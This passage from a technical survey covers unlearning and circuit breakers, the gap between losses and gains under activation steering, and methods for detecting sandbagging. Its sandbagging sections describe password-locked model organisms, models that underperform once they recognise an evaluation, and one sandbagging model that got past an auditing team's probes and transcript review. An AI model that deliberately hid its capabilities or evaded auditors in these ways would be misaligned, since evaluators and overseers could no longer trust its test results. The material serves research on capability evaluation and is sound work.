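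RMU remains a common baseline, and researchers have proposed several refinements. AdapRMU bases the size of the disruption on the length of the original activation instead of using a fixed c, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs activations without regard to the features they contain, even though dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap in those activations. It proposes a version that selects which features to disturb.

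### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking uses similar training to stop a model from producing harmful answers, even when it has the knowledge to produce them. Chat models normally learn to refuse harmful requests, but a cleverly written prompt can get past the refusal and draw out a full answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trains the model so that, once it begins a harmful answer, its activations diverge from those that would produce the rest.

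For harmful text, the training reduces

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h(old), h(new)))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For example, if the original activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) gives a cosine of 0 and no loss. The maximum stops the training at 0, because otherwise it would keep pushing the activation towards the opposite direction. Unlike RMU, this method needs no random target and no choice of c. Zou and colleagues found that it gave the best balance between robustness and preserved ability.

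A retain loss again keeps the activations on ordinary text close to the originals. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts to weighting the two losses equally. The retain set includes ordinary conversations. It also includes harmless requests that sound harmful, so that the model does not learn to break down whenever a prompt contains an alarming word.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | MT-Bench | Average of general benchmarks |
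|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 7.60 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breaking | 9.8% | 7.53 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.1% | 8.05 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breaking | 3.8% | 8.00 | 68.3 |

The first column averages over nine kinds of attack and a no-attack condition. On these figures, circuit breaking passes all three measurements when the target is harmful answers. However, Schwinn (2024) found in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a modified version of one of these attacks succeeded every time, and warned that the robustness claims may be too optimistic.

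The results of Zou and colleagues also provide little evidence about whether circuit breaking removes knowledge. A model whose answer turns into nonsense halfway through may still contain the knowledge needed to finish it, which is why researchers can also use circuit breaking to build model organisms that have an ability but don't display it.

### Suppressing features only when the topic appears

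Sparse autoencoders can make suppression conditional without retraining the model. The operator picks features that are active on the unwanted topic and, when the topic is detected, fixes them at a value that disrupts the answer. Activations on all other text are unchanged. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) tests this approach on the 1,273 biosecurity questions of the WMDP benchmark and checks retained knowledge on part of MMLU. The paper presents it as an alternative to RMU, whose weight changes are hard to interpret and take a lot of computation to learn.

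With any conditional method, the average cost to other skills depends on how often the condition is met by mistake:

average loss = share of harmless questions affected × loss on those questions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the method wrongly intervenes on 2% of harmless questions and that accuracy on those questions falls from 80% to 30%. Average accuracy across all harmless questions falls by only one point, which would be hard to notice on a general benchmark. But for a vaccine researcher whose questions trigger the intervention nearly every time, accuracy would fall by almost 50 points.

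A conditional edit is also easy to undo. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can restore the original model by leaving out the autoencoder, whereas undoing RMU takes at least some work.

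## Why losses are often larger than gains

On standard boards, subtracting the skill vector from Karvonen's larger chess model lowered its win rate by 57.7 percentage points, while adding the vector raised it by only 2.7 points. It is hard to tell whether losses are generally larger than gains, because the model's starting score and the choice of scale both affect the comparison, and Karvonen did not steer with equal strength in both directions.

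### The asymmetry claim

Let S(α) be the model's score at steering strength α, with positive α pointing towards better performance. Then

gain = S(α) − S(0)

loss = S(0) − S(−α)

The asymmetry claim is that the loss is larger than the gain at equal dose. Equal dose means that the experimenter changes only the sign of α and keeps the same vector length, layers and token positions. The claim is equivalent to

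[S(α) + S(−α)] / 2 < S(0)

so it holds whenever the average of the two steered scores is below the unsteered score.

If the score changes smoothly with α, the gain and the loss should be almost equal at very small doses, because a short enough stretch of the curve is nearly straight. They differ noticeably only when the dose is large enough for the curve to bend.

A weaker claim is that the largest drop in score that steering can cause, at any strength, is bigger than the largest rise. This is true of almost any competent model, because a large enough vector reduces its output to gibberish.

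### The chess results on two scales

The table gives the changes in win rate from Karvonen's experiment in percentage points and in log-odds.

| Model and starting board | No vector | Added, points | Subtracted, points | Added, log-odds | Subtracted, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | +2.7 | −57.7 | +0.13 | −2.83 |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | +5.2 | −44.1 | +0.21 | −2.83 |
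| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | +26.5 | −10.8 | +1.33 | −1.16 |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | +15.6 | −12.1 | +0.89 | −1.61 |

In points, the loss is much larger than the gain on standard boards, but the gain is larger on random boards, where the models start far below their ability. However, a model that wins 16.7% of its games has only 16.7 points to lose. Log-odds do not have this floor. For a win rate p,

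log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, a rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of 0.20, and a rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75. The scale suits chess because the Elo formula also uses it, with one unit equal to about 174 rating points. The figures are approximate because Karvonen counts a draw as half a win, so a score of 16.7% could mean wins in a sixth of the games or draws in a third of them.

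On standard boards, the loss is far larger than the gain in both points and log-odds. On random boards, the larger model's gain exceeds its loss by 0.17 in log-odds, but the margin of error with 5,000 games per condition is about 0.2, so the two may be equal. The smaller model's gain is larger than its loss in points but smaller in log-odds.

The choice of scale matters because equal steps in log-odds are not equal in percentage points. Starting from 70%, raising the log-odds by one unit adds 16 percentage points, while lowering them by one unit subtracts 24. Starting from 16.7%, the same changes add 19 points and subtract 10. A vector with symmetric effects in log-odds would therefore seem to harm strong players more than it helps them, and the reverse for weak players.

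### Unequal doses

Karvonen subtracted the vector at more layers than he added it. In the larger model, he subtracted it at layers 1 to 15 and added it at layers 11 to 15. In the smaller one, he subtracted it at layers 3 to 7, with twice the strength, and added it at layers 4 to 7. Multiplying the number of layers by the strength gives a rough total dose, which was 3 times as large for subtraction in the larger model and 2.5 times as large in the smaller one. He also reports the best result he found for adding and for subtracting. The experiment therefore supports the weaker claim about how far steering can move the score in each direction, but it does not test the claim about equal doses.

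Karvonen's second vector, made from the skill probe, allows a slightly better comparison because he scaled it to a fixed length. In the smaller model, he added and subtracted it at the same layers, 5 to 7, with strengths of 0.6 and 1.2. The loss in log-odds per unit of strength was nearly three times the gain. In the larger model, the loss per unit of total dose was about twice the gain. This suggests that unequal doses do not explain the whole difference. But these calculations assume that the effect is proportional to the dose, and Karvonen reports this vector's gains only on random boards and its losses only on standard ones.

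### Little room to improve

Karvonen in effect attributes the small gains on standard boards to the models having little ability that they weren't already displaying. If the vector can draw out existing ability but not add any, the amount of unused ability limits the gain, while a loss can continue until performance reaches its minimum. The large gains on random boards support this explanation.

A lack of headroom can explain why a gain is small, but not why adding a vector sometimes does harm. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) steered a small Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, such as refusing requests, and tested it on questions with two possible answers. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer, adding a difference-of-means vector lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviours,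 by 7 to 53 points. If a lack of headroom were the only problem, the probability would have stayed about the same.

The harm may come from how experimenters build the vector. Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the single vector that moves the activations of unwanted answers to those of wanted ones with the smallest average squared error. The calculation leaves out the vector's effect on activations that are already in the right place.

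The same reasoning may explain part of the asymmetry in chess. Suppose that a model's activations when it plays well are roughly its activations when it plays badly plus the skill vector v. If the model is playing well, subtracting v produces activations typical of weak play, which later layers can process. Adding v moves the activations beyond those of good play, to values that may never have occurred in training. If the model is playing badly, adding v produces activations typical of good play. This fits the large gains on random boards, where Karvonen's probe labelled almost every game low-skill, but he did not measure where the steered activations ended up.

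### More ways to fail than to succeed

A problem may have one right answer and thousands of wrong ones, so a change to the activations that is unrelated to the right answer is more likely to break a correct solution than to fix a wrong one. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) used 512 problems to test vectors meant to make a model's arithmetic reasoning more accurate. Steering at more points in the solution changed more outcomes, but most of the additional changes were for the worse.

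If p is the share of questions that the unsteered model gets right, r the share of its wrong answers that steering repairs, and b the share of its right answers that steering breaks, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pb

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, correcting a quarter of its wrong answers raises accuracy by 5 points, while making a quarter of its right answers wrong lowers it by 20. To raise accuracy overall, the vector must correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it makes right answers wrong.

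Having many steps does not by itself make losses larger. If each of 10 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole solution succeeds 60% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 99% adds 31 points, while lowering it to 91% subtracts 21. The explanation therefore assumes that a disturbance is more likely to spoil a step than to improve it. This is plausible for a random vector, but less so for a skill vector, whose direction experimenters choose because it separates good performance from bad.

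### Vectors that work on only some inputs

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chat model's behaviour. Steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Adding a vector and subtracting it can both lower a model's score, as an invented example shows. A model answers 240 of 300 questions correctly. Adding the vector pushes the model toward the correct answer on two thirds of the questions and away from it on the other third, and subtracting the vector reverses these pushes. A push toward the correct answer repairs a quarter of the wrong answers it affects, and a push away breaks a quarter of the correct ones. Adding the vector therefore repairs 10 answers and breaks 20, a net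 loss of 10. Subtracting it repairs 5 and breaks 40, a net loss of 35. If the model had started with only 60 correct answers, adding the vector would have produced a net gain of 35, and subtracting it a net gain of 10.

Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the vector. The size of the difference seems to matter less. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and how well steering worked. Two groups can have very different averages and still overlap if each is widely spread. Both studies concern behaviours and traits rather than competence, so a skill vector could backfire on a larger or smaller share of questions.

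### Activations outside their normal range

Later layers learn to process the activations that occur in training, and adding a large vector of either sign can push activations outside that range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) represents this by assuming that the model's ability to process its activations declines as steering strength grows in either direction. This decline reduces gains and adds to losses. If a vector would otherwise raise or lower a score by 10 points, depending on its sign, and the decline lowers the score by 6 points either way, the gain is 4 points and the loss is 16.

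Several experiments that vary the dose fit this account. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that a small Llama model became more accurate on GSM8K and on commonsense questions as the strength increased, then less accurate at the largest strength tested. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested both signs, with strengths up to 1.37 times the typical length of an activation. The share of truthful answers was 41.9% without steering, 52.4% at a strength of +0.69, 43.1% at +1.37 and 36.5% at −1.37. At the largest dose, the loss of 5.4 points exceeded the gain of 1.2. At half that dose, the gain of 10.5 points exceeded the loss, which was at most 5.4 because the share rose steadily between −1.37 and zero. However, the effect appeared only in trials where a particular one of the two possible answers was true, so the vector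 may have favoured an answer rather than the truth.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost certainly produces activations that no prompt could produce. This is limited support, because the new activations could still be extremely close to ones that a prompt does produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives better evidence. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, moving activations in a straight line led to unnatural predictions, while moving them along the curve where normal activations lie changed the answers smoothly and in order.

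If distance alone caused the damage, a random vector of the same length would do as much harm as a learned one. Yang and colleagues tested a control vector made by splitting the training examples into two random groups and subtracting one group's average from the other's. On their smaller model, it lowered relevance by 0.012 points and fluency by 0.004, while the difference-of-means vector lowered them by 0.265 and 0.260. However, the averages of two random groups are usually close together, so the control vector may have been much shorter. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also reports that, in control experiments, the effects depended on the learned direction rather than on disturbance in general.

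If steering damages a model generally, it should also make the model's text less coherent. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models with features and found that the least coherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the most coherent. But the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.30, so coherence accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy. In chess, Karvonen's check on legal moves rules out a general collapse as the cause of the large losses.

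*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) suggests that the model is far more sensitive to some components of a steering vector than to others. It proposes subtracting the components to which the model is most sensitive, which leaves the vector's length and direction almost unchanged. If these components cause the general damage, removing them should make gains and losses closer in size.

### Vectors that track something other than skill

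A vector may also change the style or format of the answers rather than the model's skill. If so, reversing the vector won't necessarily cause a matching loss.

Højer and colleagues improved Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K by subtracting their vector, but this is not a clear counterexample to the asymmetry claim. Their method finds only the line along which the activation differences vary most, and does not determine whether adding or subtracting the vector should help. Im and Li also found that this line can be almost perpendicular to the direction that separates wanted from unwanted answers. To test the asymmetry claim with such a vector, an experimenter should first use separate questions to find out which sign improves performance.

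Højer and colleagues also added and subtracted the vector at equal strengths in their two Pythia models. In the smaller model, adding it changed the predictions gradually, while subtracting it changed them much more and erratically. The model also became more certain of its predictions, which suggests that the vector was pushing it towards one particular wrong word. A loss of that kind is weak evidence about reasoning. In the larger model, the predictions changed by similar amounts in both directions.

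On multiple-choice tests, a strong vector can make a model choose the same letter whatever the question. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a vector can act as an "answer-token button". If adding a vector makes a model always choose A and subtracting it makes the model always choose B, its score falls to 25% either way on a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often.

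When Yang and colleagues reversed some weak concept vectors that had raised the smaller model's MMLU score, the gains disappeared or became losses. The gains therefore probably depended on the direction of the vectors rather than on disturbing the activations in general. Where the reversed vector did no harm, the gain is also an exception to the claim that losses are larger than gains. But these results could be partly due to chance, because a vector chosen for a lucky gain will tend to score worse in any second test.

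Adding and subtracting the same vector can move a score by roughly equal amounts in opposite directions when the score does not measure competence. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured how often attacks got models to comply with harmful requests. Vectors that raised this rate when added lowered it by a roughly similar amount when subtracted, and vice versa. Complying and refusing are both easy for a chat model, so neither change requires it to find a rare right answer. This fits the idea that losses of competence are larger than gains because there are more ways to fail than to succeed.

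### An experiment to separate the explanations

Karvonen has released his models and code, so other researchers could run a fairer test. They would scale the skill vector to the same length at every layer, use the same layers whether adding or subtracting it, and compare about ten strengths, from negative to positive, with the same unsteered baseline. They would repeat this with random vectors of the same length and with vectors computed after shuffling the games' skill labels.

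The researchers would control the headroom by varying the number of random opening moves. As that number rises from 0 to 5, 10 and 20, the model should play further and further below the level it reaches on standard boards. For each kind of board, the researchers would choose an opponent that the unsteered model beats about half the time, so that the win rate has equal room to rise and fall.

They could then separate two parts of the effect at each dose:

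specific effect = [S(α) − S(−α)] / 2

general effect = [S(α) + S(−α)] / 2 − S(0)

The specific effect reverses with the sign of the vector and the general effect does not. The loss exceeds the gain by exactly twice the size of a negative general effect. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Little headroom | Gains grow with the number of random opening moves and level off near the model's standard-board strength |
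| More ways to fail | Random vectors lower the win rate even at doses that keep activations in their normal range |
| Activations outside their normal range | Both signs do harm beyond a certain dose, and less harm if the edit restores the activation's original length |
| Style or format instead of skill | The effect shrinks when the researchers fix the opening moves or, in a text model, reassign the answer letters |

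More than one explanation may be correct. If headroom limits the gains and large doses also do general damage, the win rate would rise with the dose until it approached the model's known ability, then fall at higher doses.

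## Finding withheld ability in evaluations

Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Developers use them to decide, for example, whether a model knows enough about viruses or computer attacks to need extra safeguards before release. If something lowers a model's score without reducing its ability, a dangerous model can look safe. Researchers have therefore tried editing a model's internal activations to raise its performance and find ability that it has but does not show.

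### Why a low score proves little

A low score shows only that a model did poorly under one prompt and one set of settings, so even the best score in an evaluation is a lower bound on the model's capability.

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with a plain prompt, 35% with worked examples in the prompt, and 50% after fine-tuning. Its capability is at least 50%, but it could be 70%. Testers usually accept this uncertainty because they expect the shortfall to shrink as they try harder. If their last few methods added almost nothing, they assume they are close to the true figure.

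Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, undermines that assumption. The model's shortfall may be largest on the tasks that worry the testers, survive many changes of prompt, and disappear once the test is over. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A model might underperform in pursuit of its own goal, or a malicious developer might train it to fool evaluators. A developer could also cause it by accident, by trying to remove dangerous knowledge and only hiding it.

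There is little evidence that current models sandbag unprompted. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish being able to do something from being inclined to do it. In one early experiment they review, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might be dangerous, and it did. This shows the ability to sandbag but not the inclination. In another, the model scored lower on mathematics after reading that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. This is closer to an inclination, but the researchers had supplied the goal and the threat. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-weight models for a related behaviour, in which a model behaves well only because it suspects that someone is watching, and found no sign of it. Most sandbagging research therefore uses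 model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately made to underperform.

### From a jump in score to withheld ability

The case for using internal edits as a test runs as follows:

1. An edit makes the model score much higher on questions that played no part in building it.
2. The edit does not contain the answers or teach the skill.
3. The unedited model therefore already had the ability.
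4. No ordinary cause, such as a poor prompt or the wrong answer format, explains its low score.
5. The model was therefore withholding the ability.

Training is the kind of edit most likely to have taught a model the answers. Taylor and colleagues trained models on a single example of a solved task. In tic-tac-toe against a program that always replies the same way, most models rose to nearly 100%, since they could repeat the winning moves from the example. Another model was hiding 13 percentage points of its ability on hacking exercises but gained about 35 points from one example, so more than half of the gain did not come from hidden ability.

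A fixed steering vector cannot hold the separate answers to a hundred new questions, though it could still favour a particular answer letter.

A change of format can greatly raise a model's score even when the model was not sandbagging. Mack and Turner's arithmetic vector did this just by making a small model write out its working.

Poor prompts cause the same problem, as they did with Ruscio and Thompson's factual questions. Taylor and colleagues tested sandbagging and ordinary models with a range of system prompts, including Bible verses, which should not help with coding problems. Many of the prompts, some of them irrelevant to the task, helped the ordinary models at least as much as the sandbagging ones.

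A jump in score can therefore show that a model had unused ability, provided the edit did not teach it that ability, but it does not show why the ability went unused. For some decisions the reason does not matter, because a model that can help with a weapon under a better prompt is dangerous either way. But if a model underperformed strategically on one test, it may have done so on others, which makes all its low scores harder to trust.

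### One edit, forty-eight model organisms

The most detailed study of such edits dates from August 2026. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, used three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They made each one underperform in four ways:

- A prompt told the model to give wrong answers.
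- Fine-tuning taught it to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a password.
- Reinforcement learning taught it to answer wrongly when the prompt announced an evaluation.
- Circuit breaking, added to a password lock, disrupted its activations whenever the password was missing.

They made 48 organisms, with one prompted organism per model and five of each trained kind. Each organism answers well under an honest condition, such as when the password is present. The questions were school-level multiple-choice science questions, such as what a switch does in an electrical circuit.

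At each layer, Tan and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token of 40 questions, separately for the honest and underperforming conditions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction v. They then ran the model in the underperforming condition and, at one layer, replaced the activations' coordinate along v with its average from the honest condition.

They chose the layer using 20 other questions and measured accuracy on 100 more. They calculated how much of the gap between the underperforming score and the honest score had been recovered, and counted 70% or more as a success.

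| How the model came to underperform | Successful runs | Median gap recovered, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3 of 3 | 85% to 92% |
| Fine-tuning with a password | 12 of 15 | 85% to 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 13 of 15 | 93% to 99% |
| Circuit breaking | 0 of 15 | 1% to 5% |

Excluding circuit breaking, the edit succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. When Tan and colleagues reused the same directions and layers on a second set of science questions, the edit succeeded in 25 of the 33, with a median recovery of 82%.

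The edit almost certainly did not teach the models any science, because it sets one coordinate to the same value for every question. Even before the edit, the fine-tuned organisms answered only 0% to 4% of the questions correctly, when random guessing would get about 25%. A model can only avoid the right answer that reliably if it can identify it. The evidence from the reinforcement-trained organisms was weaker, because ten of the 15 gave the same letter for every test question, which on its own looks like ignorance.

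### Why the timing of the edit matters

Tan and colleagues explain these results with a two-step account. Early layers detect the condition, such as a missing password, and write a signal to underperform along v. A later layer reads that signal and settles on an answer, which it stores in the rest of the activation vector. A single edit should therefore work only in a certain window:

last layer that writes the signal ≤ edited layer ≤ layer at which the answer is settled

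Later layers write the signal again if the edit comes too early. If it comes too late, the wrong answer is already in the part of the activation vector that the edit doesn't change.

To estimate where a model settles on its answer, they removed the part of each activation along v and compared the remaining parts across questions:

ratio = average distance between questions given the same letter / average distance between questions given different letters

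A ratio near 1 means that the activations do not yet reflect the letter the model will choose. The layer where the ratio drops most sharply is the estimate of where the answer settles. In one fine-tuned Llama model organism, the signal was strongest at layer 15 and the answer settled near layer 22. Editing any single layer from 11 to 19 worked, a range close but not identical to the predicted window.

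The account also allows for models in which no single edit works. In one reinforcement-trained Qwen organism, the model was still writing the signal after the answer had begun to settle. One edit recovered 44% of the gap, five edits together recovered 76%, and editing every layer in the upper two thirds of the model recovered 95%. But in 11 of the 33 runs, editing all those layers recovered less than editing the single chosen one.

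Across the 33 runs, the layer where the signal was strongest had a correlation of 0.84 with the best layer to edit. The estimates were much worse at predicting which runs would fail. In all five failures, the signal peaked no later than the layer at which the answer seemed to settle, so there should have been a window in which an edit could work. In five of the successful runs, the signal peaked after that layer. In one Mistral organism, the answer seemed to settle at layer 19 of 32, yet an edit at layer 30 recovered the whole gap. These cases do not refute the account, because the peak only approximates the last write and the method for finding the settling layer may be inaccurate. But an auditor could not yet use the two estimates to tell in advance whether an edit will work.

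In circuit-broken organisms, many layers write the signal and change the rest of the vector at the same time, so editing one direction cannot separate the two. Tan and colleagues therefore turned to the layers' attention, which reads earlier tokens through stored vectors called keys and values. They ran the model on the password once, saved the keys and values it produced, and inserted them at every layer while the model answered questions without the password.

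This recovered the whole gap on all three models, both the circuit-broken ones and the ordinary password-locked ones. The stored vectors are exactly those the model would have computed if the password had been in the prompt, so, as Tan and colleagues prove, the two runs must give the same answers apart from rounding errors. More usefully, a wrong password in the same format worked about as well as the right one. By the same proof, an auditor could have unlocked these models just by typing that wrong password into the prompt.

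### Why this is not yet a test for an unknown model

To calculate the direction and the target value, Tan and colleagues needed the model's activations in a condition where they knew it was answering honestly. An auditor with an unknown model does not know which prompts, if any, produce honest answers. If the auditor knew of such a prompt, comparing the model's scores with and without it would reveal the hidden ability, and the edit would add only an explanation of how the model hides it.

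The honest examples might not have to cover the dangerous topic. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses the same kind of edit and reports that two to five pairs of activations are enough to find the direction, and that a direction from one dataset can recover ability on another without loss. An auditor could then build the edit from harmless questions and apply it to dangerous ones. But the model would have to underperform on the harmless questions too, at least in some known condition, because otherwise they would provide no such pairs.

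All 48 of Tan and colleagues' organisms were hiding an ability, so the experiment does not measure a false-alarm rate. An auditor would need to know how often the same procedure raises the scores of models that are merely bad at science or badly prompted. A failed edit also would not show that a model is hiding nothing, because the edit failed on every circuit-broken organism and on five of the others.

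The model organisms are also simpler than the models that evaluators worry about. Researchers implanted the underperformance and tied it to a piece of text in the prompt, and each answer was a single letter. In a long programming task, a model could underperform through many small choices, without settling on a wrong answer at any single layer or moment. Tan and colleagues suggest looking for a way to build the edit from correct answers alone, without an honest run to copy.

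Both methods need access to the model's internals, and an auditor with that much access can often fine-tune the model instead. But editing activations leaves the weights unchanged and is less likely than fine-tuning to teach the model something new.

### Searching for sandbagging under realistic conditions

Researchers had been testing ways to recover hidden ability for about two years. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples restored their performance. The same year, Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. If a model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt the underperformance before it disrupts the skill, so the model's score can rise when an ordinary model's would fall. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared several methods and found that fine-tuning could recover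 ability from circuit-broken models but steering largely could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* disputes the general conclusion against steering, but it claims to match fine-tuning only on password-locked models.

In these studies, the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a harder trial with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic (Taylor et al.). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking exercises, graduate-level science questions and tic-tac-toe.

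The blue team could also examine a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, that it knew to be honest. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations, then another 80 hours when it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each ordinary model.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before training | After training |
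|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Ordinary, with odd habits of phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Ordinary, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Ordinary, a disguised copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Its percentages probably overstate its confidence, since the rules rewarded extreme answers, but it also ranked the models poorly.

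Cedar was a 70-billion-weight model that imitated a much smaller one unless its prompt contained a password, so its mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a weak model. Its transcripts contained nothing suspicious for the blue team to find, unlike those of the organisms that score below chance. The false alarms had several causes. An automated reader treated Baobab's garbled calculations as strong evidence of deliberate failure. Yew was the honest reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The layers made it seem larger, so the blue team expected it to perform better and found its failures suspicious.

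Linear probes for deception did better than reading transcripts. They correctly gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks, but the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on the scores. The probes also responded to double negatives, which the red team had trained Baobab and Oak to overuse. They could not detect Oak's sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites further evidence that such probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

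Training on one correct example of the test task was the most effective method. It raised Cedar's scores above the level the password unlocked, which is how the blue team caught it. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, so Oak's large gain became known only after the game. Training also raised the scores of ordinary models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it, and the honest reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles.

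Training on a different task was less reliable. Training on one science example raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged only on those exercises, barely improved after training on other tasks. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help with either model.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried noise injection knowing which models were sandbagging. They divided each model's best score under noise by its score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was not. Noise typically doubled the score of models that were only following an instruction to underperform. The method therefore seems to work much better on prompted sandbagging than on sandbagging trained into the weights.

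Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers train a model on correct examples of the task before measuring dangerous capabilities, even if they don't suspect it of sandbagging. Training a model that wasn't sandbagging does little harm, because the aim is to bring out as much ability as possible. The training may also teach the model some new skill and so raise its score, but overestimating a dangerous capability is safer than underestimating it.

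This advice is hard to follow when nobody can supply correct examples, as in open-ended research. Fine-tuning on another model's answers may also disrupt how a reasoning model works, and a model that recognises when it is being trained could perform well then and underperform at other times. The trial was small, with one blue team, and both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from models that sandbag for their own reasons.

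### Steering a model's recognition of tests

If a model underperforms because it recognises a test, steering it to treat the test as ordinary use might restore its score. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tried this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 1,000 questions from the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The model answered 58.6% correctly with an honest prompt and 15.6% when prompted to underperform deliberately.

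Steering along a probe direction for test recognition recovered less than 5% of the gap. Steering with the best sparse autoencoder feature recovered 25%, and adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model it was in real use recovered 83%. Features related to deception or testing were generally among the more effective, but a feature for Japanese emoticons also recovered 21.8%.

Random guessing explains most of these gains. The questions have four options, so a model that stopped following the instruction and guessed would score about 25%. That alone would recover

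(25 − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6) = 22% of the gap

which is almost exactly what the emoticon feature achieved. The best feature brought the model's score to only about 26%. These features may have disrupted the instruction to answer wrongly without bringing back any knowledge. The prompt sentence brought the score to about 51%, far above guessing, so the knowledge was certainly there.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the probe direction failed because the model was following an explicit instruction to sandbag, which applied whether or not it thought the test was real. Haroen and colleagues studied a case in which the model's beliefs did matter. They prompted Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, to act as if it had a hidden goal, and attached a note to ordinary data-analysis questions saying that evaluators would treat high scores as a sign of danger. The model sandbagged on 43% of the questions.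 In many other cases it doubted the note and answered honestly. After fine-tuning on invented documents that made the note more believable, it sandbagged on 96%. It never sandbagged without the note. They used fine-tuning rather than steering, but the result shows that a model's beliefs about a test can greatly affect its score.

Tan and colleagues' experiments on models trained with reinforcement learning provide better evidence for steering. The models underperformed when told in the prompt that they were being evaluated, and overwriting their activations' coordinate along one direction restored most of their performance in 13 of 15 runs. However, the direction came from comparing prompts with and without that statement, so it may represent recognition of the test, the decision to answer wrongly, or both.

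### Testing the configuration that people use

A test result describes one configuration of a model, which includes its weights, system prompt, tools, sampling settings and any internal edits. The result may not apply if people use a different configuration, even one that differs only slightly. Oak's score on the hacking exercises changed by 13 points depending on the indentation of the list of available tools, because the red team had used that indentation as its password.

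A steering vector can make the model people use differ from the one that was tested, and this is easy to overlook because the weights file doesn't change. A developer might test a model without a vector and then serve it with one that improves its programming, or test it with a vector that suppresses dangerous chemistry and then release the weights without it. In both cases the test would understate what users can do with the model. A developer may also limit a model only when serving it to customers, as with the limits on AI-development work in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Tests of the unlimited model would then overstate what customers get.

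Evaluators should therefore test the configuration that will be served, and test again if it changes. The developer should record every vector, its layer and strength, and the conditions under which it is active. An outside tester can check the record by sending the same questions to the tested model and the public service. A check with few questions can miss a small change. If the two models' true scores are 80% and 75%, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors with 1,000 questions each, but less than one with 100. A check will also miss a vector that is active only on topics the questions don't cover.

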